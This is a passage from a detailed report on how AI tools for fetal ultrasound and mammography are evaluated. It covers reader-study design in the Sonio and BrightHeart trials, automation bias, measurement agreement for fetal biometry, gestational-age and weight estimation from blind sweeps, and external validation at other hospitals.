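Other studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic. They did significantly better and differed less from one another in the clinic. *Screening mammography: test set data can reasonably describe actual clinical reporting* compared radiologists' clinical reports with their readings of test sets and reached the more reassuring conclusion stated in its title.

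Readers seem to flag more cases in laboratory studies than they would in practice. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists with no limit on recalls recalled between 18.5% and 34% of women, compared with about 10% in Australian practice. The researchers suggest that this was partly because the radiologists knew that no one would actually be recalled. The radiologists may also have expected more cancers than usual, and they did not have the women's histories or earlier mammograms.

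Some of the laboratory effect cancels out in a study of AI assistance, because the readers are in the laboratory both with and without the tool. But the measured gain can be wrong. If the AI helped radiologists find half of the cancers they would otherwise miss, it would add 15 percentage points of sensitivity at the clinic's miss rate and 6 at the laboratory's, so the laboratory result would understate its value.

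The mix of cases can also make the AI look more useful than it is. In the Sonio study, a third of the images were abnormal. With that many abnormal images, most of a good tool's alarms are correct and readers soon learn to trust it. The researchers therefore can't tell whether clinicians would still act on its alarms in screening, where most are false.

Hiding known cases in the normal workload, as Evans's team did, avoids most of these problems. Hospitals could do this where doctors read stored ultrasound images, as long as the system intercepts the reports before anyone acts on them. It would not work in English screening, because there is no separate reading session.

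## What two fetal ultrasound reader studies found

Two French companies, Sonio and BrightHeart, have tested their fetal ultrasound software in reader studies, and in both, doctors were much more accurate with the AI. The doctors in Sonio's study judged single images of the brain, chest and abdomen, while those in BrightHeart's judged whole examinations of the heart. The gains are large partly because of the study designs. In both studies, the software alone did about as well as the doctors using it, or better.

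### Sonio: single images

The 13 doctors recruited by Morisset and colleagues recognised 54.2% of the abnormal findings without the software and 88.5% with it. Specificity rose from 80.7% to 87.9%. The AUC rose from 0.689 to 0.909, a gain of 0.219 (95% confidence interval 0.185–0.253). Sensitivity rose for every doctor, by 18 to 66 percentage points, and specificity rose for ten of the 13. Average reading time fell from 40 to 23 seconds per image.

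For a test with only yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here that average is 0.67 without the software and 0.88 with it, close to the AUCs the team reported. The gain therefore comes mostly from doctors changing their decisions, not just their confidence scores.

The FDA summary of Sonio's software gives the AUC for each of the eight findings.

| Finding | AUC without AI | AUC with AI |
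|---|---|---|
| Cavum septum pellucidum (a fluid-filled space in the brain) absent | 0.567 | 0.884 |
| Great vessels in the wrong position | 0.616 | 0.872 |
| Chest organs on the wrong side | 0.616 | 0.906 |
| Corpus callosum (the bridge between the brain's halves) absent | 0.646 | 0.899 |
| Abdominal organs on the wrong side | 0.696 | 0.953 |
| One of three vessels near the heart absent or an unusual size | 0.736 | 0.904 |
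| Ventricles unequal, or one absent | 0.742 | 0.916 |
| Stomach abnormal | 0.840 | 0.955 |

An AUC of 0.567 is barely better than guessing, which is surprising for doctors qualified to read fetal scans. This is most likely because only the aided doctors had a checklist of findings on their screens. The researchers also counted a finding as absent if a doctor did not mention it, so an unaided doctor who never thought to check for the cavum was marked as having missed that finding. This lowered unaided sensitivity and so increased the measured gain from the aid. It probably had the opposite effect on specificity, because saying nothing about a normal image counted as correct.

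According to the FDA summary, the software cannot assess the two findings about organs on the wrong side without information about which way the fetus is lying. A doctor looking at a single image needs the same information. Morisset's team does not describe giving it to the doctors, and if the unaided doctors lacked it, the comparison on these findings was unfair. The two findings make up 64 of the 250 abnormal images because the team chose about 31 images for each finding, however rare it is in practice.

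Showing the doctors still images also favoured the software. At work, a doctor can watch the heart beat and check a doubtful view against the next one. Sonio's software normally analyses one image at a time, so still images put it at much less of a disadvantage. The doctors also worked quickly. The researchers asked them to finish 750 images in about two days. At 40 seconds each, that is more than eight hours of unaided reading. Some of the doctors did not mainly read fetal scans, and nobody tested their proficiency beforehand. That probably lowered the unaided scores too, although a tool meant for ordinary practices should be tested on the kind of doctors who work in them.

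Five of the nine authors have worked for Sonio. Their employment gives the company a say in choices like these, most of which enlarged the gain, though it does not alter any doctor's answers. Outsiders can't easily rescore the results because the data are not public, but the team will consider requests for access.

The team's defence is partly convincing. It did not filter the images for quality, and the test set came from 47 sites and four makers of scanner. The researchers argue that the doctors' low sensitivity and higher specificity without the software reflect a habit of avoiding false alarms. They also point out that still images make the task harder for the AI as well as for the doctors. Their claim that having a third of the images abnormal does not affect sensitivity or specificity is less convincing, because the mammography experiment by Evans's team suggests that the proportion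 of abnormal images can affect both.

A smaller study of an earlier version, reported by Sonio's team in an abstract in *Oral Concurrent Session 3* (2025), also found a large gain. Five physicians reviewed 1,453 images, and their sensitivity rose from 40% to 70%. The two sessions were only a week apart, so some physicians may have remembered images.

### BrightHeart: whole examinations

*Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Software* (2025) describes BrightHeart's reader study, led by Jennifer Lam-Rachlin of Mount Sinai in New York. Seven obstetrician-gynaecologists and seven specialists in high-risk pregnancy reviewed 200 examinations from 11 centres in the United States and France. Half of the examinations contained at least one of eight findings that suggest a heart defect, such as ventricles of unequal size. The table shows the results alongside Sonio's.

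| | Sonio | BrightHeart |
|---|---|---|
| What doctors saw | One still image | All images and clips from an examination |
| What unaided doctors had to report | Anything abnormal | Whether each of the eight findings was present |
| What the main result counts | One finding on one image | Any suspicious finding in the examination |
| Abnormal cases | 250 of 750 | 100 of 200 |
| AUC without and with AI | 0.689 and 0.909 | 0.825 and 0.974 |
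| Sensitivity without and with AI | 54.2% and 88.5% | 78.2% and 93.5% |
| Specificity without and with AI | 80.7% and 87.9% | 75.9% and 97.0% |
| Reading time without and with AI | 40 and 23 seconds per image | 274 and 226 seconds per examination |
| Sensitivity of the software alone, on a larger test set | 93.2% | 97.7–98.7% |
| Specificity of the software alone, on a larger test set | 90.8% | 96.3–97.7% |

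BrightHeart's study design is better than Sonio's in two ways. Its unaided doctors had the full recording, and they had to consider each of the eight findings, so the improvement with AI can't come from a checklist that only the aided doctors saw. These differences probably explain much of why BrightHeart's doctors had a higher AUC without AI than Sonio's did.

The weak point is the low unaided specificity. The doctors wrongly reported a suspicious finding in about a quarter of the normal examinations. At that rate, the clinic of 10,000 would have nearly 2,400 false alarms, and real clinics could not function with that many. In the pilot study, *AI-Enhanced Detection of Congenital Heart Disease Suspicion in Second Trimester Ultrasounds*, Lam-Rachlin, Punn and colleagues (2024) tested eight doctors on 37 cases and found an even lower unaided specificity of 54.6%. They suggested that the high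 share of abnormal cases might explain the difference from clinical practice.

The 21-point gain in specificity is therefore unlikely to carry over to screening. Doctors who rarely raise false alarms have little room to improve, and the software could make them raise more. At the aided specificity of 97.0%, the clinic would have about 300 false alarms, whereas Cochrane's estimate for current scans implies about 21. Cochrane counted false diagnoses rather than suspicious findings, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but it is clear enough that aided reading would produce more false alarms.

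The study included only examinations with interpretable clips of three standard heart views, so its results don't apply to defects that sonographers miss because they never get the view. Some of the recordings were fetal echocardiograms, according to a conference abstract of the study in *Oral Plenary Session 1* (2025). Specialists record these with great care, and often because someone already suspects a defect. This probably made the abnormal hearts easier to spot without help and so reduced the gain.

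The published confidence interval for the aided reading time, 218 to 234 seconds, is too narrow, so the saving in time is less certain than it looks. The interval is what one gets by treating all 2,800 aided readings as independent, but they came from only 14 doctors and 200 examinations.

BrightHeart paid for the study, according to Mount Sinai, and four of the conference abstract's 24 authors worked for the company. The detection rate with the AI was 93.5%. Mount Sinai's article gives it as more than 97%, but that figure is the AUC.

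### Scoring by finding or by examination

Sonio's study scored each finding separately, so a doctor who reported unequal ventricles when the great vessels were in the wrong place was marked as having one miss and one false alarm. BrightHeart's main analysis would count the same mistake as a success, because the doctor correctly called the examination abnormal. This scoring is reasonable for deciding whether to refer a patient.

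Scoring by examination also gives the software several chances to be right, because a malformed heart often shows more than one finding and flagging one is enough. In the FDA summary, BrightHeart's software found between 87% and 96% of each type of finding, if inconclusive results count as misses, but it flagged 97.7% of the examinations that had any finding.

False alarms accumulate in the same way, and this matters more for Sonio's figures. Its software covers six standard views. If a doctor using it raised a false alarm on 12.1% of normal images, and the errors were independent, 54% of healthy fetuses would have at least one false alarm during the scan. The real figure would be lower, because errors on the same fetus tend to cluster and a doctor can check one view against another, but the study does not give enough information to calculate how much lower. The 87.9% specificity therefore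 applies to single images, not to a whole scan.

The standalone study of BrightHeart's software by Zelop and colleagues is more relevant to a clinic. The software flagged 271 of 280 examinations with known severe CHD, cleared five and was inconclusive on four. In the clinic of 10,000, about 30 fetuses would have a severe defect. If the study's figures held there, the software would flag 29 of them and about 230 others, a positive predictive value of 11%. BrightHeart has since changed the software slightly. The FDA summary of version 1.2, from December 2025, gives a sensitivity of 98.4%, up from 97.7%, and a specificity of 97.0%, down from 97.7%, with inconclusive results counted as negative. BrightHeart did not repeat the reader study for this version because it considered the differences minor.

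### What doctors did when the software was wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In prenatal scanning, it could lead a doctor to accept a false alarm, or to stop looking for abnormalities when the software flags nothing.

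Sonio's software disagreed with the expert panel in 12% of cases. Of these disagreements, 26% were misses and 64% were false alarms. Morisset's team does not account for the other 10%, which may be images that the software could not analyse. The doctors followed the software in 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. They often overruled false alarms about organs on the wrong side, but seldom overruled those about the position of the great vessels.

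If a "case" means an image, the software was wrong on about 90 of the 750 images. Combining this with the doctors' overall accuracy roughly shows what an average doctor did with the software's help.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 abnormal images | Flags 227. The doctor accepts 214 flags and dismisses 13. | Misses 23. The doctor also misses 16 and finds 7. |
| 500 normal images | Clears 442. The doctor agrees on 426 and raises 16 false alarms. | Raises 58 false alarms. The doctor accepts 44 and overrules 14. |

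Morisset's team describes the corrections as a sign of synergy between doctor and AI. By this estimate, the average doctor corrected 21 of the software's errors and added 29 new ones. The numbers are too rough to show that the doctors made the results worse, but they are no evidence that doctors using the software did better than the software alone.

The figures of 70% and 76% don't measure automation bias by themselves, because some doctors would have made the same errors without the software. Unaided doctors missed 46% of all abnormal images, and they might have missed most of the 23 that the software missed, which were probably harder than average. The evidence of bias is stronger for false alarms. Doctors wrongly reported a finding on about 19% of normal images when unaided, but agreed with the software's false alarms 76% of the time. Some images may look abnormal to both doctors and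 software, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

A study of lung tissue diagnosis shows that an agreement rate can be misleading. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI. The AI's suggestion was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those, or 78%, close to Sonio's figures. But in 81 of the 93, their unaided diagnosis had also been wrong. The AI's wrong suggestions turned a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one only 12 times, while 477 diagnoses went from incorrect to correct with the AI's help.

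### Experience and the effect of wrong advice

Studies in other imaging fields mostly find that the least experienced readers gain the most from correct advice and lose the most from wrong advice. The clearest small experiment is *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists looked for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one healthy vessel as suspicious, so the researchers could compare the two readings to see what the false alarms changed.

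The three least experienced radiologists were sure that a falsely marked vessel was healthy in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. With the AI, they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times, up from 9. The three most experienced were sure in 19 of 30 readings either way. But the least experienced also had the largest gain in sensitivity for real aneurysms, from 69% to 100%. With three people in each group, the size of these effects is very uncertain.

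Wrong suggestions can mislead more experienced readers too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. These drops overstate the harm of wrong advice because they measure it against right advice rather than no advice. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, and a commercial tool with that error rate would probably lose its users' trust.

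*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, found that misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancers. Accuracy stayed about the same among trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, found a milder effect. Incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points.

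The gains from real tools are more modest and also depend on experience. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, sensitivity rose by 4.7 points among junior trainees, 8.7 among senior trainees and 2.0 among consultants, though the consultants' gain was not statistically significant. But experienced doctors can also benefit when the task is hard enough. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports a gain of 42.6 points among emergency specialists on subtle cases of collapsed lung.

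This makes it risky to apply one average gain to every clinic. Morisset's team compared the doctors' AUCs by experience but did not break down its analysis of the software's errors the same way. A trainee and a fetal medicine specialist may respond quite differently to the same false alarm.

### Useful trust and over-reliance

A doctor trusts an AI usefully if they change their mind when the AI is right and they were wrong, and keep their own answer when the AI is wrong and they were right. Agreement rates mix these situations with cases where the advice made no difference. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, counted them separately. When the AI was right and the dermatologist's first answer was wrong, they switched in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. When the AI was wrong and their first answer was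 right, they kept it in 487 of 569 cases, or 86%. The dermatologists showed little over-reliance, but they did not act on most of the advice that would have corrected them, and their accuracy barely improved.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting the changes in both directions. Sonio and BrightHeart already have nearly all the data for this, because every doctor in both studies judged every case with and without the software. They could report how often a correct unaided answer became wrong after a wrong output. Doctors' answers also vary from month to month, so the researchers would have to subtract the changes that occur when the software is right or gives no output.

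Those counts would still come from a collection with far too many abnormal cases. By the estimate above, about 80% of the software's alarms in the Sonio study were correct. If only 1% of the images had been abnormal, about 7% of the alarms would have been correct. A better test would hide a few known software errors among mostly normal scans, at about the rate the tool makes them in practice, and compare doctors who see the wrong output with doctors who see no output.

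Software might reduce the problem by withholding doubtful outputs. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some of an AI's predictions limited the harm from automation bias but led to more missed diagnoses. BrightHeart's software can label a finding inconclusive, and it would be useful to know whether doctors take this as a reason to look harder or as a sign that nothing is wrong.

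Live scanning adds a difficulty that is absent with stored images, because the person who sees the AI's output also decides where to point the probe. In an experiment described in the thyroid review, 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI tool. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and the operators' biopsy recommendations did not improve. In fetal scanning, a sonographer reassured by the software might move on before getting a clear view of the great vessels. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, software given a poor or wrongly labelled view can produce a confident wrong answer, which enters the patient's record if the sonographer accepts it.

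## Testing tools that measure the fetus

Reader studies count right and wrong answers, but a tool that measures the fetus gives a number, which always has some error. If the tool reads a 175 mm head circumference as 177 mm, it hasn't missed anything or raised a false alarm, so sensitivity and specificity don't apply. Researchers need to know how large the errors are, whether the tool tends to measure too high or too low, and whether a second measurement would give the same number. This applies to head circumference, abdominal circumference and femur length, and to the fetal age and weight that clinicians calculate from them.

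There is also usually no true value to check the tool against. Researchers can't measure a fetus's head directly at 20 weeks, and by birth it is about twice the size. They therefore compare the tool with a sonographer, whose measurements also have small errors.

### Agreement in millimetres

In this invented example, a sonographer measures the head circumference of six fetuses. A second operator then uses the tool to measure each fetus on two separate scans.

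| Fetus | Sonographer | Tool, first scan | Tool, second scan | Tool (first) minus sonographer | Tool, first minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 mm | 169 mm | 169 mm | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 172 mm | 177 mm | 176 mm | +5 | +1 |
| 3 | 175 mm | 178 mm | 179 mm | +3 | −1 |
| 4 | 178 mm | 185 mm | 184 mm | +7 | +1 |
| 5 | 181 mm | 183 mm | 184 mm | +2 | −1 |
| 6 | 186 mm | 192 mm | 192 mm | +6 | 0 |

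The *bias* is the average difference between the tool's measurement and the sonographer's (tool minus sonographer), here +4 mm. The standard deviation of these differences is 2.4 mm. Bland and Altman's 95% *limits of agreement* are the bias ± 1.96 standard deviations, or −0.6 to +8.6 mm. The difference should fall between these limits for about 95% of fetuses. A Bland–Altman plot shows each difference against the average of the two measurements, so a bias that grows with head size appears as a slope.

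Researchers should decide in advance, on clinical grounds, what limits are acceptable, as they should with a non-inferiority margin. The limits calculated from a study are estimates, and each could be out by about 3 mm with six fetuses or about 0.8 mm with 100.

*Repeatability* is how closely measurements agree when the same operator measures the same fetus again in the same way. The tool's two readings differ by at most 1 mm, and their limits of agreement are ±1.8 mm. *Reproducibility* is how closely measurements agree when something changes, such as the operator or the scanner. Researchers have to test both on new scans, because most software produces the same measurement each time it analyses the same stored image.

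Two other common measures can be misleading. The correlation between the tool and the sonographer is 0.96, which looks excellent only because correlation ignores bias. The mean absolute error, the average size of the differences regardless of direction, is 4 mm, but it combines bias with random error. Subtracting 4 mm from every reading would reduce it to 2 mm.

### From millimetres to due dates and percentiles

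Clinicians often convert head circumference (HC) into age with a formula published by Hadlock and colleagues, which *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) also uses. With HC in centimetres,

age in weeks = 8.96 + 0.540 × HC + 0.0003 × HC³.

A head circumference of 175 mm corresponds to a gestational age of 20.0 weeks, and each extra millimetre adds about 0.6 days. The tool's 4 mm bias would make the fetus look 2.3 days older. At 33 weeks, the same bias would add 3.8 days.

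Suppose a clinic changes the due date whenever the scan and the woman's last period disagree by more than ten days. If a sonographer measured a fetus as eight days ahead, the woman would keep her due date. The tool would measure the same fetus as just over ten days ahead, and the clinic would move her due date ten days earlier.

In the UK, about 85% of women have a scan at 11 to 13 weeks, which usually settles the due date. The anomaly scan then shows whether the fetus is a normal size for its age. Suppose head circumference in healthy fetuses at 20 weeks averages 175 mm with a standard deviation of 8 mm (round figures for illustration). In the clinic of 10,000, about 300 fetuses should fall below the 3rd percentile and 300 above the 97th. With a bias of +4 mm, the tool would put only about 90 below the 3rd and about 840 above the 97th. Random error with a standard deviation of 2.4 mm would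 have a much smaller effect, raising each group from 300 to about 360.

Sonographers made the measurements behind most percentile charts, so a tool that places the skull's edge more accurately than they did would give the wrong percentile on those charts. When a clinic tracks growth between two scans, a constant bias cancels out, but the random errors of the two scans add up.

### Why overlap scores can mislead

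To measure the head, many tools use a neural network to mark the pixels that belong to it, then fit an ellipse to the marked area and calculate the ellipse's circumference. Developers usually compare the tool's outline with an expert's using the Dice score, which is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 1. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026), a paper on handheld probes, reports that several models score above 0.97 on the HC18 head images, with errors under 2 mm.

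The same Dice score can come with different errors in head circumference. For a circular head 175 mm in circumference, an outline drawn half a millimetre too far out all the way round has a Dice score of 0.982 and makes the circumference 3.1 mm too large, because each extra millimetre of radius adds 6.3 mm. If the outline is half a millimetre too far out along half of the skull and half a millimetre too far in along the rest, the Dice score is the same, but the errors roughly cancel and the measured circumference is almost correct.

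Turan Özsoy, Şen and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-Oriented Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Automated Fetal Head Biometry*, compared three networks on 1,918 images from 206 healthy pregnancies. All three had Dice scores between 0.981 and 0.982 and a mean absolute error in head circumference of about 1.9 mm. The network with the highest Dice score also had the smallest average errors for head circumference and length, but another network was more accurate for head width. Only one pair differed significantly in width error (P = 0.04), and the Dice scores of those two networks did not differ significantly (P = 0.47).

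This is only weak evidence that overlap scores mislead. The difference in width error was 0.05 mm, and the researchers made 12 such comparisons, so one P value of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. Errors in head circumference did not differ significantly between any of the networks. The geometry of the outline is a better reason to check the measurements themselves.

The 1.9 mm error is probably also optimistic. The researchers calculated the reference measurements by fitting ellipses to outlines drawn by hand on the same images, so a badly chosen slice or a wrong conversion from pixels to millimetres would affect the reference and the tool's measurement equally. A radiologist had selected clean standard views beforehand. The researchers also split the data by image, although each pregnancy supplied 7 to 13 images, and they acknowledge this may have inflated the results.

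Ages calculated from outlines raise a similar problem. The best model in *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* had a mean absolute error of 1.2 days, which the paper describes as better than the recommended clinical precision. But that error reflects only how well the model traced the head. Healthy fetuses of the same age differ in head size, so with the 8 mm standard deviation assumed above, the formula would be wrong by nearly four days on average even if every head were measured perfectly.

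### The measurements in PROMETHEUS

In the PROMETHEUS trial, two sonographers scanned each woman, one with the AI tool and one without. The sonographer without the tool measured the head's circumference and width, the abdomen and the femur three times each and chose the best reading of each. The AI combined tens or hundreds of readings per scan into one estimate, which it displayed with an error range. Day and colleagues later ran the software on the video of the manual scan to get a second AI estimate for each fetus.

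For all four measurements, the AI's two estimates agreed more closely than the sonographers' repeated readings. The AI's test was harder because its two estimates came from scans by different people, while each set of manual readings came from one sonographer within one scan. The researchers also reduced the spread of the manual readings by a third, because three readings naturally spread more widely than two. Much of the AI's advantage probably comes from averaging, and sonographers would have narrowed the gap by averaging their three readings.

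The AI's head circumferences were on average 4.94 mm larger than the sonographers', while its abdominal circumferences were 0.26 mm smaller. The trial had no gold standard, so it could not show which measurements were right. By Hadlock's formula, 4.94 mm corresponds to about 3.5 days of gestational age at 25 weeks, the average age of the fetuses in the trial. An outline drawn 0.8 mm too far out would produce such a difference and still have a Dice score of about 0.98. Close repeatability doesn't rule this out, because a network that always draws the outline too far out makes the same error each time.

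Day and colleagues point out that the bias would be easy to subtract. This works if the bias is the same for large and small heads and on other scanners, but the trial used only one model of scanner. They also report that, with the bias removed, the AI differed from a sonographer by less than two sonographers differ from each other. The figures for sonographers come from a 2012 study of other women, so the comparison is rough. Day and colleagues also planned the whole analysis of measurements after the trial.

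### Estimating age from simple sweeps

Some tools don't need standard views. In a *blind sweep*, the operator moves the probe along set lines over the abdomen without having to interpret the image, and software estimates gestational age from the video. In *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment*, novices with eight hours of training made three vertical and three horizontal sweeps. Such tools are mainly for places with few sonographers.

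To test a tool that estimates gestational age from an ultrasound sweep, researchers need a reference, their best estimate of the true age, and a comparator, the estimate a clinician would have made on the day of the sweep. The best reference is usually the age calculated from crown–rump length, the length of the fetus from head to bottom, measured by 13 weeks and 6 days. Pregnancies from in-vitro fertilisation have a known conception date, but studies disagree about whether these fetuses grow at the usual rate in early pregnancy. The comparator is usually the age estimated from the sonographer's measurements, which becomes less accurate as pregnancy goes on because fetuses of the same age differ more in size.

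Three prospective studies cover different stages of pregnancy. The first is by Jeffrey Stringer and colleagues (Medical Xpress, 2024). Angelica Willis of Google Research and colleagues published the second in July 2026 (AuntMinnie, *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age*). *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, by Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026), is the most recent.

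| Study | Who moved the probe | Weeks | AI's mean absolute error | Comparator and its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stringer, 2024 | Novices | 14–27 | 3.2 days | Sonographers' measurements, 3.0 days |
| Willis, July 2026 | Five novices | 16–36 | 4.2 days | Sonographers' estimate by Hadlock's formula, 4.5 days |
| Eisenkolb and colleagues, September 2026 | 32 trained sonographers | 11–13 | 2.1 days | Crown–rump length, 0.8 days (estimated) |

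The Stringer study has the most useful design for its purpose. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-powered ultrasound tool aids novices in obstetric imaging*, it enrolled 400 women in the first trimester so that crown–rump length could establish the true gestational age. Novices later scanned the women with a cheap battery-powered probe. The AI's estimates were within seven days of the true age in 90.7% of assessments, and the sonographers' estimates were in 92.5%.

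Willis's team adapted the model using 120 women in Chicago, then tested it on 192 others there and 193 women in Nairobi. The AI was no worse than the standard estimate, within a margin of one day. According to Kumari and Meena (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings*, sonographers made the standard estimate. Because the study included pregnancies up to 36 weeks, part of the comparison is with sonographers at the stage when their estimates are weakest. Five operators are too few to show how much novices vary.

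Training may affect sweep quality a good deal. The system rejected 7.9% of sweeps by the Chicago novices, who had a handout, spoken instructions and a short demonstration, and 1.8% of sweeps by the Nairobi novices, who had six hours of hands-on training. Kumari and Meena describe a pilot in Sierra Leone in which 81 health workers performed 2,315 sweep examinations, of which 83.8% were good enough to analyse. *Automated Quality Assessment of Blind Sweep Obstetric Ultrasound for Improved Diagnosis* (2026) treats the effect of badly performed sweeps on the estimates as an open question.

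In early pregnancy, the AI is tested against a much stronger comparator, crown–rump measurement by sonographers. Eisenkolb and colleagues studied 285 women, each with two crown–rump measurements by different sonographers and two AI estimates of gestational age obtained by the same operator. The AI always gave a result, and its first estimate took a median of 23 seconds. But its two estimates differed by 1.4 days on average and agreed less closely than the two sonographers' measurements.

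The team then used a statistical model that treats the true age as unknown and both methods as imperfect. Under this model, the AI's mean absolute error falls from 2.1 to 1.8 days. By a rough calculation from the published figures, most of that fall comes from leaving out the AI's bias, which made fetuses look 1.3 days too young, and little from allowing for errors in crown–rump length. The team also reports an error of 0.8 days for the average of two AI estimates, but this figure assumes that each method has its own "true" age, so it isn't much use to a woman, who needs one due date.

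The same software appeared more accurate on stored images. Its developers, Benson, Walton and colleagues, trained it on more than two million images. *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence* (2025) reports their results, with errors of 1.7 days at 14 to 18 weeks and 2.8 days at 18 to 24 weeks, significantly better than standard measurements. At 10 to 14 weeks, the error was 1.3 days on still images and 2.5 days on 36 video clips. Eisenkolb and colleagues suggest that the software does better on stills because sonographers save only good images, whereas a video includes everything the probe passes over.

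None of this shows how well midwives would do with the tool in early pregnancy. The protocol *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* describes a study of 969 women in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa that should help answer this. Trained midwives will make the sweeps with a handheld device at 11 to 13 weeks and again between 14 and 27 weeks. A sonographer's measurements at the first visit will be the reference.

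### Estimating weight

Fetal weight estimates can be checked against a gold standard, the baby's weight at birth. An abstract by Pokaprakarn, Rittenhouse and colleagues in *Oral Concurrent Session 6* (2026) reports a model that estimates fetal weight from ten-second sweeps. The team trained it on pregnancies in the United States and Zambia and tested it on 970 visits within a week of delivery. The mean absolute error was 218 g for the AI and 260 g for Hadlock's weight formula, which uses standard measurements. The AI came within 10% of the birthweight in 71% of cases and the formula in 63%.

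The model was also better than the formula at identifying babies of 4,000 g or more, who are more likely to have a difficult birth. The AUCs were almost the same (95.3% for the model and 94.8% for the formula), but sensitivity at a fixed specificity matters more to a maternity ward. At a specificity of 95%, the model found 73% of the large babies and the formula found 62%.

Part of the AI's advantage may come from accounting for growth between the scan and the birth. Hadlock's formula estimates the weight on the day of the scan, and a fetus near term gains roughly 25 to 30 g a day, so the formula would fall about 80 g short if the baby arrived three days later. The team trained the AI on babies born up to two weeks after the scan, so it could learn to add the average gain. Reporting each method's bias separately would show how large this effect is. The test also covers only fetuses about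 to be born, so it doesn't establish how well the model would detect poor growth at 28 or 32 weeks, when doctors could still act on it.

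## Testing a finished model at other hospitals

A clinic that adopts an AI tool will run it on scans unlike those used to build it. External validation measures how much accuracy the tool loses as a result. Researchers test the finished model, unchanged, on data from places, times or devices not used to build it. Internal validation also uses new patients, but from the same source as the training data. As *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out, this keeps the hospital, the period and the patients' ethnic mix the same, which makes the test easier.

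*Temporal* validation uses later scans from the same hospital to check whether accuracy lasts as staff, software and referral habits change. *Geographic* validation uses scans from other hospitals, and *device* validation uses scans from a make or model of scanner that was absent from the training data. A new hospital usually has different scanners too, so a geographic test often changes several things at once. This makes it a realistic test of how the model will perform in a clinic, but if accuracy falls, it is hard to tell why.

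A test is external only if its scans come from hospitals that supplied no training data, however many hospitals are in the dataset. Azzam and colleagues collected their own scans from seven institutions and at least 13 scanners, but the same sources supplied both the training and test sets, so their AUC of 0.985 is an internal result.

Many developers never run an external test. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) screened 318 papers and excluded 211 because they had no external test. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of tools that recognise standard fetal ultrasound views, found external tests in 27 studies (35%).

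### How to run the test

Researchers first freeze the model by fixing the network's weights, the steps that prepare and filter the images, and the alarm threshold. If they adjust any of these after looking at the new hospital's scans, they have a different model and need further scans from that hospital to test it.

They then define the new population: which hospitals and dates, which weeks of pregnancy, and whether the women came for routine screening or because someone suspected a problem. Otherwise readers can't tell whether accuracy dropped because the new patients were harder to assess. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compared a model's errors at several hospitals. At four, the model did worse than it had on its development data, but at three of those the gap shrank or vanished when the researchers compared similar patients. The larger error still matters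 to those hospitals because it affects the patients they treat.

Next, the researchers run the model on every eligible scan, or on all the affected fetuses and a random sample of healthy ones if the condition is rare. They report how many scans the model could not analyse, separately for affected and healthy fetuses. In the BrightHeart clinic evaluation, Lam‐Rachlin and colleagues collected consecutive scans over seven months, and the software checked each one for the three required heart views before analysing it, which makes it easy to count the scans that failed this check.

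For each hospital, the researchers then report the sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, and the calibration. A tool is *well calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the condition occurs. If it gives 400 fetuses a 5% chance of CHD, about 20 of them should have it. If only four do, the tool overstates the risk fivefold, even if it ranks the fetuses perfectly by risk. Developers seldom publish calibration results. The review of view-recognition tools included 12 studies of devices cleared by regulators, and only four reported the calibration and related figures that the device's approved use required.

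### Why the AUC can hold while the threshold fails

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks fetuses, but the number of false alarms in a clinic depends on where the scores lie relative to a fixed threshold. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for healthy fetuses and 3.4 for affected ones. The AUC is then 0.99, and a threshold of 1.75 gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 96%, as in the main test of Arnaout's model.

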